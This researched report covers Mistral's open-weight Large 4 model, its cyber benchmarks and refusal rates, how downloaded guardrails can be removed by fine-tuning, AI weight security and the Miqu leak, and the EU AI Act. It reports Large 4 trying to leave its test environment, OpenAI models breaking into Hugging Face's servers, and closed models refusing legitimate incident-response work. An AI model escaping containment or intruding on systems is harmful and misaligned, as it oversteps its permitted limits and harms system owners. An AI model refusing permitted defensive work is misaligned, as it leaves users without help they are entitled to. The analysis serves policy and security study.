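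Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that Le Chonk had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that Mistral had expected this and been able to prevent it. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models from China* relayed the remark and noted that the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic had behaved in similar ways, and that both companies had restricted access to their most cyber-capable systems. Stock's brief description could cover anything from a search for files in the wrong folder to a serious attempt to reach another company's computers. After release, everyone who runs the model becomes responsible for containing it, including people with much weaker test environments than Mistral's.

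On the first day of the preview, when the partners still had three weeks of testing ahead, Mistral announced that it planned to publish the weights on 27 October. It published them on 29 October. The tests could have led to a delay or better guardrails, but Mistral treated publication as the expected outcome.

Mistral also kept training the model while the partners were testing it, with three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. Unless Mistral kept giving the partners updated versions, some of their findings applied to a noticeably weaker model than the one it released.

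Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted its safeguards in response, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The company has reserved a specialised variant for selected partners, such as the security firm Orange Cyberdefense. Anyone can download the main model. Most home computers can't run it because it needs a server with several high-end chips, but a criminal group could rent one.

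### The 96.6% refusal rate

Mistral reports that the released model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate it measured among open models. Mistral ran the test itself and published these rounded figures:

| Model | Developer | Malicious cyber requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | Mistral | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 94% |
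| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 51% |

The requests were the cyber-related prompts from three public test sets. JailbreakBench contains 100 requests for harmful behaviour in ten categories, one of which is malware and hacking. StrongREJECT contains about 300 forbidden questions on subjects from crime to disinformation, and is designed to distinguish harmful answers that are useful from empty ones. AgentHarm contains requests for harmful tasks, such as cybercrimes, that require a model to use the tools provided over several steps.

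Only a small part of each set concerns hacking, so the three-point gap between Mistral and Moonshot may reflect only a few prompts. The gap between either of them and DeepSeek is much too large to explain that way. Mistral's refusal chart also omits Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash, both of which beat Large 4 in Mistral's chart of cyber ability. The refusal chart includes no closed models either.

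Even if the 96.6% rate held for every kind of malicious request, about one in 29 would still succeed. An attacker who can reword a request and try again needs only one success. Developers can also train their models on public test prompts, deliberately or by accident, and the models may then score better than they would on unfamiliar requests.

Refusals in cybersecurity are hard to measure mainly because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. To prove that a flaw is real, a defender may need a program that exploits it, and an attacker could use that program to break in. Mistral says its guardrails distinguish defensive tasks from offensive ones, and the high refusal rate and strong cyber scores together suggest that they do when the purpose is clear. But the model can infer the purpose only from the user's words and the surrounding files, so it may be unable to distinguish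 a defender from an attacker who claims to be testing their own company's software.

The 96.6% figure is reasonable evidence that Large 4, as delivered, refuses openly malicious requests. It is weak evidence of how the model responds to determined attackers, and it doesn't apply to copies that their owners have trained not to refuse.

### Why guardrails do not survive a download

A model learns to refuse through training, just as it learns grammar or programming. Developers train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, adjusting its weights until it also refuses new harmful requests. This leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place, so a model that refuses to write malware usually still has the programming knowledge to do so.

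Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training by training the model further on examples in which it answers. This takes far less data and computing than the original training because it only has to change one behavior. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes using less than $200 and a single graphics chip to retrain Meta's largest chat model of the time until it refused about 1% or less of the harmful requests in the tests. Large 4 is much bigger and would cost more to alter, but the method does not depend on size. Users can also edit the model's internal calculations to suppress the signal that leads to a refusal.

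The other guardrails, filters and monitoring, remain on the provider's servers when users download the model. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how Mistral warned users about this when it released Large 4. Users who host the model themselves have to build their own safeguards.

Mistral is already changing the safeguards on its own service based on live monitoring. Those improvements do not reach a downloaded copy unless its owner installs them, and Mistral does not see what people ask that copy to do.

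The licence cannot fill this gap. Large 4's terms allow further training and commercial use, but companies need a separate agreement to offer the model as a service. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers an earlier model, lets users modify the weights but excludes companies with monthly revenue above $20 million. These limits protect Mistral's sales. Even a strict ban on misuse would do little to stop someone already planning a crime.

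Developers could make guardrails harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This is more practical for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because a model that knew nothing about software flaws would be useless to the security firms that Mistral wants as customers.

Stock accepts that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access," as he said in a report carried by CNA, the Singapore broadcaster. He meant this partly as a selling point. He told Journal du Net that it would be much harder to cut off a model whose weights are all over the internet, and that giving everyone these cyber defences was crucial. But any dangerous ability that someone later finds in Large 4 would be just as hard to withdraw. The company had already lost control of one model in January 2024, when someone leaked its weights.

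### The case for defenders

Mistral argues that companies defending themselves need models that do not refuse legitimate work and that no one can take away. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that in June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks to comply with an American export-control order. A bank that had built its security work around either model would have had to find a replacement at once. Stock told Nolan that "business continuity" was the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries.

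The best example of harmful refusals came a month later. During a test, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but the models' guardrails blocked much of the work. This slowed the staff down while they were still dealing with the attack, and they switched to an open model from Z.ai.

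Mistral says Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from security competitions, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* also quotes Mistral as arguing that attackers increasingly jailbreak closed models (trick them past their guardrails), while defenders who follow the rules face the refusals.

Independent tests by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, support part of this. Tom's Hardware's *Independent tests rank Mistral’s new trillion-parameter Large 4 the best AI model* lists the preview's scores on the three tests in the firm's Cyber Index. In CyberGym-E2E-AA, a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then fix it.

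| Model | Weights | CyberGym-E2E-AA | CWE-Bench-AA | DeepsecBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | Open from 29 October | 82% | 51% | 16% |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open | 79% | 63% | 26% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 78% | 57% | 24% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 0% | 63% | 37% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 1% | 58% | 27% |

Artificial Analysis notes that Astra and Opus declined some tasks, which made them useless on CyberGym, as Mistral says. But both models beat Large 4 on the other two tests, so a defender would lose some capability by giving them up. Luna's 78% also shows that closed models do not have to refuse this work. OpenAI can allow it on a less capable model and block it on its most capable one because it controls access to both.

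Continuity of service is a good reason to give customers their own copy of a model, but it does not require giving everyone a copy. Mistral could license the weights privately to banks, hospitals and public agencies, which would then be as safe from a sudden cut-off as with an open release. A likely objection is that vetting takes time and favours large organisations. A small hospital facing a cyberattack at night may have no contract with an AI company and no time to apply for one. Open release helps that hospital if it or a contractor has the staff and hardware to run a trillion-parameter model.

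Attackers already had similar models, which also counts in Mistral's favour. Large 4 gets 51% in Mistral's own chart of Cyber Index scores for the final release, behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%. These figures contradict Stock's claim to Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model on cyber, but they make the release look less dangerous, because an attacker who could download MiMo gains little from a second model of about the same strength. However, this reasoning implies that only the leading developer ever needs to hold back, and Mistral says it wants to lead.

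Whether open release helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on how quickly defenders can act. They can use Large 4 to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, but many organisations take weeks to install a fix, and an attacker needs only one unpatched system. Mistral has shown that its model is useful for defence and that closed models sometimes refuse legitimate work, but it has not shown that the benefits outweigh the extra attacks, which its critics have not measured either. The dispute also reflects a broader disagreement about AI risk. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed American executives' warnings of an existential threat as self-serving.

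### Nous Research and low refusal as a selling point

Mistral advertises a model that helps defenders and refuses attackers. Nous Research, an American startup, treats most refusals as a defect. Its best-known models, the Hermes series, are mostly other companies' open-weight models that it has trained further, so it is not a frontier developer in the same sense as Mistral. Early versions were built on Mistral 7B, and the largest Hermes 4 model, from August 2025, is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

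Nous describes Hermes as neutrally aligned, meaning that the model should follow the user's instructions and values instead of imposing its maker's. To measure this, Nous built RefusalBench, a set of requests in 32 categories that models commonly refuse. A higher score generally means fewer refusals, whereas on Mistral's test of cyber requests it means more. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) reports a score of 57% for Nous's largest model in reasoning mode, compared with about 18% for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.

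Even Nous sets some limits. It reversed the scoring for three categories, so that a model earns credit for refusing requests involving harm to minors, human trafficking and exploitation, or suicide and self-harm. A user could retrain Hermes to drop those refusals too, but the scoring shows that Nous does not consider every refusal censorship.

Another weakness of RefusalBench is that it counts a refusal as a failure without measuring how much harm an answer could do, which matters for anyone using it to argue for fewer guardrails. A model can lose as many points for refusing to write a violent scene in a novel as for refusing to help with a real crime. A high score therefore shows that a model is compliant, which some writers and researchers want, but not that its answers are safe to give to strangers.

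Hermes also shows how little control the original developer keeps. Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests and published separate tools for filtering them. Nous, a company with investors, then used the same family of models to make Hermes, which it openly promotes for refusing less. Mistral's licence also allows retraining, so another company could change Large 4's 96.6% refusal rate just as easily.

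## The Miqu leak of 2024 and the security of model weights

Mistral chose when to publish the weights of Large 4, but in January 2024 someone else uploaded a model that the company had shared only with selected customers. Although the leak seems to have done little harm, it shows how a small developer can lose control of a model without anyone breaking into its servers.

### From the upload to Mensch's confirmation

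On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted files named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. The name suggested a model with about 70 billion weights, ten times as many as Mistral 7B. According to VentureBeat, an anonymous user, possibly Miqu Dev, linked to the files from the message board 4chan the same day.

People who tried the model found it surprisingly good. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, it came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in most early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time.

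The model's prompt format and name both suggested that it came from Mistral. The uploader told users to write prompts in Mistral's format, and a model usually works best with the format its developer used in training. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, asked on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Some users suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, since it often released models by posting only a download link.

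Arthur Mensch ended the speculation on 31 January when he wrote, in a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024), that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start working with a few customers quickly. It finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, so the leaked model was about four months old.

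Quantising a model means storing each weight as a shorter, less exact number. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at four bits, usually with some loss of quality. The smaller copy runs on cheaper computers. It is also easier to smuggle out, a problem that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines for data centres.

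A watermark is a hidden mark that helps a developer recognise its model or trace a copy, but it does not stop anyone from running the files. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer.

Mistral did not appear to try to have the leaked files removed. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still there when VentureBeat published its article. A takedown would have achieved little by then, because one user had already converted the files back to a longer number format. The conversion doesn't restore the lost precision, but it makes further training easier.

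Models from large companies can leak too. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counted one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited Miqu and a Meta model that leaked in March 2023.

### Every customer is another way in

If a developer sells access to a model but keeps the weights on its own servers, a thief has to get past the developer's security. Giving customers copies lets a thief target the customer with the weakest security, and any customer's employee with access to the files can leak them. According to Mensch, an employee of an early-access customer leaked the model this way.

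The risk grows quickly with the number of customers. If each customer independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten customers, 39% with fifty and 63% with a hundred. The 1% is only an illustration. Some customers, such as large banks, may protect a model better than a startup can, but a single careless customer could still leak the weights.

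Mistral has commercial reasons to accept this risk. Contrary Research, which writes about private companies for investors, describes Mistral's models as built for businesses to run on their own machines, and Cohere also offers private installations. A startup that refused customers who want this would give up one of its main advantages over OpenAI.

A developer can reduce the risk by setting security rules for its customers and checking that they follow them. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, required the company to document how its models would meet the security standard even on a partner's systems. METR quotes no similar rule from Magic, G42 or Cohere, and the security section of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) does not include one. Such a rule would matter most for Cohere, because private installations are central to its business.

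### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins, and then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand:

| Level | A system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
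| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, a developer keeps the weights on servers instead of laptops and tracks every copy on its network. At SL3, it gives fewer people access and has them use the weights through software that makes copying difficult. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four, and SL5 eight.

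RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, and the first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. Experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. To prevent a leak like Miqu, Mistral would have needed something close to SL3 on the customer's systems as well as its own. That is a lot to ask of a company that has just agreed to try an unfinished model, and a startup with few security staff would struggle to check that the customer had complied.

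Few outsiders know what level any developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that nobody states this publicly, but estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. If this guess is right, a determined employee could still steal the weights at many of these developers.

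### What the companies promise

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly, which makes its framework a convenient benchmark. The RAND levels in the table are approximate for the other developers:

| Developer | When stronger security applies | Attackers it names | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Once its models are proficient at a listed threat | Non-state actors, "eventually" states | SL3, later SL4 or SL5 |
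| G42 | As models become more dangerous | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups | SL3 to SL5 |
| Cohere | At all times | Insiders, and outsiders using methods such as phishing | None stated |
| xAI (2026) | At all times | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders and state-sponsored groups | SL3 or SL4 |
| Google DeepMind | When a model reaches a set capability | Those in RAND's definitions | SL2 to SL4 |

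Magic bases its measures on RAND's report and acknowledges that its guardrails depend on keeping control of the weights. But it promises the stronger measures only "if and when" it sees evidence that a model is proficient at one of the threats Magic has identified, such as cyberattack. RAND warns that some measures for the highest levels could take years to put in place. If Magic waited for its trigger before starting work, it would have a dangerous model without adequate security for some time.

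G42 makes the most ambitious promises of the four. Theft by a state-sponsored group should be "highly unlikely" even at the second of its four levels. The third and fourth levels should both withstand concerted attempts with state support, so it is hard to tell what the fourth adds. The measures G42 describes for its third level, encryption and approval by several people, fall short of its goal. RAND includes basic encryption at SL1 and approval by several people at SL3, a level meant to stop criminals and insiders. Against states, RAND adds measures such as isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

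Cohere describes standard security practices in more detail than Magic or G42 do. It requires multifactor authentication, pays outsiders who report flaws, and restricts access to unreleased weights more tightly than access to other systems. However, it does not specify which attackers these controls are meant to stop, or promise stronger controls for more capable models. Both omissions are consistent with Cohere's decision to leave catastrophic risks out of its framework.

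xAI's promise has become broader but less definite. In 2025 the company claimed that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. In June 2026 it promised to maintain a "Security Goal", a document that identifies the attackers it must defend against, including insiders and states. It no longer claims that its current measures would stop any of them, and it does not promise to publish the document. xAI does say that it bases its controls on NIST 800-171, an American government standard for protecting sensitive information, which RAND also includes in SL3.

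Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the version that METR quoted in December 2025, recommends only SL2 for a model that could give meaningful help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research. It recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate Google's own AI research, but says that the whole industry would have to adopt that level.

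Google DeepMind therefore sets a lower minimum security standard for some dangerous models than the one xAI claimed to have met in 2025. xAI's weights aren't necessarily safer, because Google's actual security may far exceed its framework's minimum, and an auditor can check a specific level with a published list of measures more easily than a general assurance.

### Why a company that publishes weights still needs security

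Even a company that gives models away has reason to guard any it doesn't publish. RAND says there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published it. But Mistral reserves one cyber variant of Large 4 for selected partners, and a thief could release that version to everyone.

If someone had leaked the weights of Large 4 in the first week of its preview, Mistral could no longer have delayed the release or strengthened the guardrails before release, even if its outside testers had then found a serious danger. Mistral had at least learned to share less than it did with the Miqu customer, since the testers used a private service.

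The Seoul promise not to release a model that is too dangerous also depends on keeping the model secure until the developer has decided whether to release it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised changes. Tampering is a particular danger for an open-weight developer, because a flaw secretly planted before publication would spread to everyone who downloaded the model.

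Developers also need security to protect their customers' data. A bank may train an open model on its own documents, and models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so the bank's version is confidential even though anyone can download the original. A developer that stores customised models for its clients has to protect them even if it releases its own models openly.

### Leaks in 2025 and 2026

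There appears to be no publicly documented case from 2025 or 2026 of anyone stealing or leaking a frontier developer's unreleased weights. This is only weak evidence that none occurred, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

The closest case involves Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses. In November 2026 it extended its disclosure of a data breach to include datasets and model weights, according to Cedar News' *Fireworks AI breidt bekendmaking over datalek uit met datasets en modelgewichten* (2026). Fireworks is not a frontier developer, but many smaller developers and their customers rely on outside hosts like it.

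Mistral suffered a code leak in May 2026. When someone offered Mistral code for sale that September, the company denied a new breach (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*). The code on sale closely resembled the material from May. Code can reveal how a company trains its models, which is one of the main secrets left to a developer that publishes its weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's approach to this kind of knowledge in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They note that it can be harder to protect than weights, because a few lines of code or a short conversation may give it away.

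Anthropic had two failures in the spring of 2026, neither involving a reported theft of weights. In March, a misconfigured publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including drafts about an unreleased model called Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). In April, the company investigated a report that outsiders had used the model. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that they got in through a system for Anthropic's suppliers, partly with access one of them had as a contractor's employee.

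The Mythos case resembles the Miqu leak because in both, a worker at an outside company had access that the developer could not fully supervise. But the Mythos users reportedly gained access to a running model, which Anthropic could cut off, while the Miqu leaker had the model files.

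## Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the EU's rules for frontier models

The European Union's AI Act legally requires much of what companies voluntarily promised at Seoul. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German startup that built language models for companies and governments, spent much of 2023 trying to keep duties for model developers out of the law. In 2025 both signed the Code of Practice that explains how to meet those duties.

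### Lobbying over foundation models in 2023

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI according to its use. It placed the heaviest duties on AI for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or medical care, and contained almost nothing on general-purpose models, then called foundation models. After the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament added them in its version of June 2023, which would have required developers to assess and reduce the risks of every foundation model before releasing it.

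About two weeks later, more than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus published an open letter against this. They argued that regulating foundation models heavily, whatever their use, would burden European companies with disproportionate costs and legal risks. They wanted the law to set broad principles and leave the details to a body of experts. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, signed it. He was an adviser to Mistral, then about two months old, and owned shares in it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed too, so support was not limited to European startups. Billy Perrigo of TIME reported that month that OpenAI had lobbied separately to keep its general-purpose models out of the law's high-risk category.

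By autumn 2023, Cédric O was warning that the law could kill Mistral. In November, the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper that took much the same position as the startups. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models through codes of conduct. Developers would have to publish model cards but would face no penalties at first. The governments insisted that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself.

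Both startups had good access to their governments. Cédric O and Arthur Mensch of Mistral sat on the committee that advised the French prime minister on generative AI. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, took part in the event where Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of about $500 million in November 2023. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the AI Act, publicly said that Mistral was defending its business, not the public interest. This doesn't prove that the companies changed their governments' positions, since France and Germany had their own reasons to want a European rival to OpenAI.

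The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, after about three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). At the time, probably only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini had exceeded that threshold.

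The startups therefore won substantial concessions. At first, the strictest duties applied to none of their models, and developers could still use codes of practice to comply. But the law still included duties for models, and within days Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

Mistral soon looked less like Europe's independent, open alternative. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also made a small investment, and released its best model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the law in the Parliament, said that European regulators had been played.

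### The startups' arguments and the replies

In a public post in November 2023, Mensch argued for regulating how foundation models are used. He compared a foundation model to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language. He also argued that if the law required safe products, the companies building those products would demand safe models, and developers would compete to supply them.

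Placing the duties on a model's users works well for harms that depend on the setting. A recruiter, for example, can test whether a model ranks job applicants unfairly. It works badly for biological weapons or cyberattacks, because a criminal misusing the model will not assess its safety. Unlike a programming language such as C, a model may also have learned about pathogens and software flaws in training. Only the developer can leave such knowledge out, and it can test the model once on behalf of everyone who builds on it. If the law had placed all the duties on users, many small firms would have been responsible for a model they had not trained and could not fully inspect.

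The argument about cost is stronger, because much of the work, such as designing a test of whether a model helps with pathogens, is no cheaper for a small developer. As an illustration, an assessment that took €2 million of staff time and outside testing would cost 2% of annual revenue for a company that earns €100 million and 0.02% for one that earns €10 billion.

The compute threshold was meant to deal with this problem. In 2023 a training run of 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and a company that could pay for one could presumably afford to test the model. That assumption has weakened as chips have improved. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds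 of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

The Code also offers simpler compliance, such as fewer reports, to small and medium-sized companies and to "small mid-caps", which have up to 749 employees and, in most cases, up to €150 million in turnover. A startup that has just trained its first large model could use these simpler terms, but Mistral is probably too large to qualify, given its expected revenue.

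Supporters of open models also argued that openness is itself a safeguard, because anyone can inspect an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and publish a correction, while users of a closed model must trust its owner. Mistral still makes a version of this argument, saying that it designed the open weights of Large 4 to "give customers control over their AI", according to ITPro. On the day of the release, Mistral's Pierre Stock said, "I'm not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist," according to CNA.

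Outside researchers find more problems when they can study a model's weights, and a law that made open release impossible would lose that benefit. But by the time they find a danger, attackers already have the same files. Under the AI Act, the case for openness counts for weaker models but not for the most capable ones. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that developers of some open-source models are exempt from parts of the documentation duty, but that the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

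### A request for delay, then two signatures

On 3 July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including Mensch, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. The pause would have covered the duties for high-risk uses and those for general-purpose models, which were due to start a month later. The Commission refused the next day.

On 10 July the Commission published the finished Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mistral said almost at once that it would sign. When the Commission listed the first signatories on 1 August, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere had accepted all three chapters, as had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia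 article. No Chinese developer was on the first list.

Mistral's decision to sign the Code is consistent with its request for a delay, because the law was going to apply anyway and the Code was the easiest way to comply. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the main attraction as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company following the Code is following the law, which reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty. A company that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it complies. That is easier for Meta, with its large legal department, than for a startup, so signing is weaker evidence of a company's commitment to safety than it first appears.

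The safety chapter was probably a formality for Aleph Alpha. In 2024 the company shifted from competing to build large models to making software that helps organisations use AI. Its Pharia model of that year had about seven billion weights, the same as Mistral's first model, and training it is very unlikely to have taken close to 10^25 operations.

The executives later got part of the delay they had wanted. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for those that are part of a regulated product, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models started on time.

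### What the safety and security chapter requires

Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the group that drafted this chapter, with six vice-chairs, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). It applies only to developers whose models carry systemic risk. They must write a safety framework, test each model against it, and explain the result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out most of the deadlines:

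| When | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release | Confirm the framework |
| Within five business days of confirming it | Give the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment and submit a report on the model |
| After release | Monitor the model and report serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected |
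| At least once a year | Review the framework |
| For at least ten years | Keep records of the safety work |

In its framework, the company must divide risk into measurable tiers, describe the safeguards it would need for each tier, and justify the level of risk it will accept. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, which the Seoul commitments did not require.

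Before release, the developer must examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other serious risks. For each danger, it works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's likelihood and severity. It may release the model only if every risk is acceptable, with a margin for weak tests and for safeguards that fail. Cohere's framework, which focuses on everyday business harms, and Naver's new one would both fall well short of these requirements if the companies trained models with systemic risk.

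According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the chapter also requires a developer to allocate four roles within the company: oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance, which means checking that the system works. The people in these roles need enough money, staff, information and computing power to do the work.

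Some requirements are hard to apply to open-weight models. If a risk becomes unacceptable after release, a developer may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, but once Mistral has published a model's weights, it can do that only on its own service. The duty to secure a model ends once the developer publishes its weights. However, independent evaluators must have free access to the model, including versions with minimal safety restrictions, and publishing the weights is one way to provide it.

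Outsiders may never see most of this work. Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and not for a model as safe as others already on the market. The Code therefore requires developers to give more detail than the Seoul commitments did, but to fewer people. CSET regards the limited disclosure as a serious weakness.

### Enforcement and Mistral's missing framework

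The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Office can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore a larger share of turnover for small companies, such as 15% for a developer with a turnover of €100 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One set, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, asked about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that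 had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients.

Attention has since been on the largest developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent incidents and the changes they had made in response. There appears to be no public sign that, by late November 2026, the Commission had asked Mistral similar questions or fined any developer under these rules. Most of the process is confidential, so we can infer little from this about Mistral's compliance.

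Mistral does not appear to have published the framework that the chapter calls for, and by December 2025 it had not published one under the Seoul commitments either. It may have given one to the AI Office, or it may believe that it has no model with systemic risk, in which case the chapter doesn't yet apply to it. These explanations imply very different things about the company's safety work, and Mistral could resolve the question by publishing a summary.

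The question probably arose before Large 4. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, estimated that training Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, although this was largely a guess. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU's rules. Large 3 and Large 4 came later, so they had no grace period.

### How much computing Large 4 took

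Mistral does not state in its documents how the law classifies Large 4, as news.at noted when the company released the weights, but enough inputs are public for a rough estimate. Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. Digi24's *Franța intră în cursa cu giganții AI din China* gives a rounder figure of 4,000 and adds that training took two months.

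Nvidia's specifications put the peak speed of each chip at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real training runs reach only part of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Meta reported about 40% for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights at each step and often runs less efficiently, so 35% is a reasonable guess:

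3,800 chips × 60 days × 86,400 seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 × 35% ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations

The result depends mostly on the efficiency:

| Share of peak speed | With 3,800 chips | With 4,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.98 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

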